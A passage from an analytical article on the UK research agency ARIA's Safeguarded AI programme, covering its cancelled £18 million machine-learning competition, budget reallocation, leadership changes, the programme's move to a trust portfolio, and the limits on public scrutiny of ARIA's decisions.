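| Machine learning, first phase | up to £1 million | Paid for full proposals in 2025 |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18 million | Cancelled, with the money intended for tooling |
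| Cybersecurity | £22 million | Eight projects, 2026 |
| Total | up to £58.7 million | |

This leaves about £0.3 million for everything else, including the nine original applications projects and the six teams from economics, law, philosophy and other fields. That can't be enough, so either ARIA awarded less than it offered in some areas, tooling received less than the full £18 million, or money from outside the £59 million has paid for part of the work. ARIA has not published a breakdown that would show which.

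ARIA's contract lists for January to March and April to June 2026 show where some of the tooling money went. Over those six months, ARIA increased its agreements with three organisations that work on the toolkit (HASH, Ink & Switch and Topos Research UK) by a total of £8.9 million. Most of this went to HASH, whose contract grew almost eightfold to £6.5 million. But HASH also works on pharmaceutical supply chains, and ARIA had said it might extend a few of the best applications projects, so some of HASH's increase may not be for tools.

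Four more increases may belong to the programme, and if all four do, the total rises to £14.5 million. They went to University College London, the University of Birmingham, the American branch of Topos, and Galois, an American formal verification company. ARIA doesn't label these increases by programme, and its lists omit any worth less than half of the contract's original value. The remaining money may therefore have gone to tooling in smaller amounts, or may not have gone to tooling at all.

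ARIA's audited accounts record spending of £2.3 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider field to which the programme then belonged, in the year to March 2025 and £14.6 million the year after. Even if all of this went to Safeguarded AI, the programme would have spent only 29% of its budget by March 2026, about halfway through its planned life.

ARIA pays for research in arrears, and most of its fields followed the same pattern, so these figures are weak evidence that the programme was in trouble. Over the same two years, spending on robot bodies rose from £1.5 million to £16.9 million, and spending on brain implants and similar devices rose from £1.7 million to £15.1 million. The missing machine-learning grant makes little difference to the figures, because the work would not have started until early 2026.

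The direct cost of stopping was small. ARIA had spent at most £1 million on first-phase proposals, less than 2% of the budget. The whole agency's accounts for the year recorded only £20,492 of "fruitless payments", money spent without getting anything in return, so ARIA evidently didn't count the first-phase grants as wasted. That is defensible, since the teams were paid to write proposals, but ARIA no longer had a use for the proposals.

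### Changes at the top

By April 2026, all four people in Dalrymple's account of the cancellation had changed jobs. Ilan Gur stepped down as ARIA's chief executive on 1 February, and Kathleen Fisher replaced him the next day. Ant Rowstron, who had suggested stopping the competition, went from chief technology officer to chief AI scientist in March. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director.

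None of this can have caused the cancellation, which came first. The change of director also doesn't look like a dismissal. ARIA described it as Dalrymple's own decision and wrote that Ammann had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him. The change came near the end of his term, and ARIA used it as its main example of how fixed terms should work. ARIA probably wouldn't have done that if it had fired him, but it would also be unlikely to publicise a disagreement.

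The handover put some strain on a small team. Ammann's promotion left her old post of technical specialist empty while she was rewriting the thesis and preparing the cybersecurity call. ARIA promised that existing tooling contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same, and said it would also hire a new specialist.

It is unclear who leads the programme now. ARIA's page listed Ammann as director in mid-2026, but by November the team list included no programme director. ARIA doesn't appear to have announced a departure or a successor. MATS still describes Ammann as running the programme, but its profile is undated. She may have left or be temporarily away, or ARIA may simply have rearranged its website when it moved the programme to a new portfolio.

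That move took place between June and November 2026. On 11 June ARIA still recorded a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Mathematics for Safe AI. Safeguarded AI now belongs to a portfolio on trust between people, devices and AI agents, introduced in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. The portfolio's other programme, Scaling Trust, led by Alex Obadia, aims to let AI agents negotiate securely and check one another's claims. Dalrymple wants to use the toolkit for a very similar purpose.

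The funding plans suggest that Safeguarded AI isn't losing importance, even though it has lost its own field. ARIA planned a joint £10 million call for the two programmes, with the first agreements in December 2026 and an estimated duration of four years. Some of Safeguarded AI's work may therefore continue well beyond the programme's planned end in 2027. ARIA warns that such plans are not commitments, and it hasn't said how the two programmes will divide the money.

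### How ARIA and DARPA stop work

ARIA is designed to make cancellations easy, so its decision to cancel an £18 million competition days before the deadline is weaker evidence of a serious problem than it would be at many other research funders. Its research agreements allow it to end future payments with 60 days' notice. It wants directors to have "freedom to cut projects and reallocate funds at short notice", and it doesn't try to spend everything Parliament allows. In 2025–26 it spent £152 million of a possible £184 million.

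ARIA was also under pressure to use that freedom. In the same year, it added "portfolio management too passive" to its three main strategic risks and introduced annual reviews of every programme. Rowstron joined in June 2025, partly to strengthen the choice of programmes, and about three months later asked Dalrymple why they didn't just stop. This new emphasis may have contributed to the question, along with AI progress.

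DARPA works in much the same way. It often divides a programme into phases and can drop a team that misses its targets at the end of a phase. Fisher, who led one of DARPA's main offices before joining ARIA, says a time limit "forces you to be decisive". Agencies like these are supposed to stop projects that have become unnecessary as well as those that aren't working.

ARIA has also changed direction in Forecasting Tipping Points, a climate programme. It planned to redirect £13.5 million within that programme to strengthen collaboration and ensure progress towards its goal. ARIA came closer to admitting a problem in that explanation than in anything it has published about Safeguarded AI.

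But this culture also makes setbacks harder to see. ARIA praises its directors for changing course, which gives them an incentive to describe a disappointment as a pivot. In the annual report, Fisher writes that "a well-understood failure is often the most direct path to progress". If the machine-learning competition did fail to attract good teams, ARIA has not explained why. An explanation would be useful to other funders that want to create a secure non-profit for AI research.

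### What outsiders cannot check

The Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request documents from a British public body, but it doesn't cover ARIA because the government wanted to spare the agency the paperwork. ARIA does answer requests under separate rules on environmental information, including a request about its duty to protect biodiversity, but those rules are unlikely to cover a competition for AI research.

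Because of the exemption, outsiders can't get the facts they need to choose between the two explanations for the lack of a winner. Only ARIA and the applicants have them. If the Act covered ARIA, a researcher could have asked how many teams applied, how reviewers scored the first-phase proposals and what Dalrymple's team told ARIA's board about them. ARIA might still have withheld the proposals as commercially confidential, and perhaps some of the advice to the board, but it would have had to justify each refusal.

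Other forms of scrutiny don't fill the gap. The National Audit Office checks that ARIA's accounts are accurate and that the agency spends money as Parliament intended. It had no observations for 2025–26, but it did not assess whether cancelling the competition was wise. ARIA's internal auditors gave their top rating to its controls for monitoring programmes, but they were judging procedures. In May 2026, the minister answered a parliamentary question about which projects ARIA was delivering by naming a few broad fields and referring to the agency's website (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026).

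ARIA's independence from AI companies has also come into question. Its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports.

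Safeguarded AI gave up its own models in favour of those from companies like Anthropic, so the assessments are relevant to the programme. But Clifford resigned almost a year after the cancellation, Dalrymple doesn't mention him in his account of it, and there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

ARIA could answer most of the remaining questions without revealing confidential information by publishing the number of applicants, a summary of the reviewers' comments and a table showing how it reallocated the £18 million.
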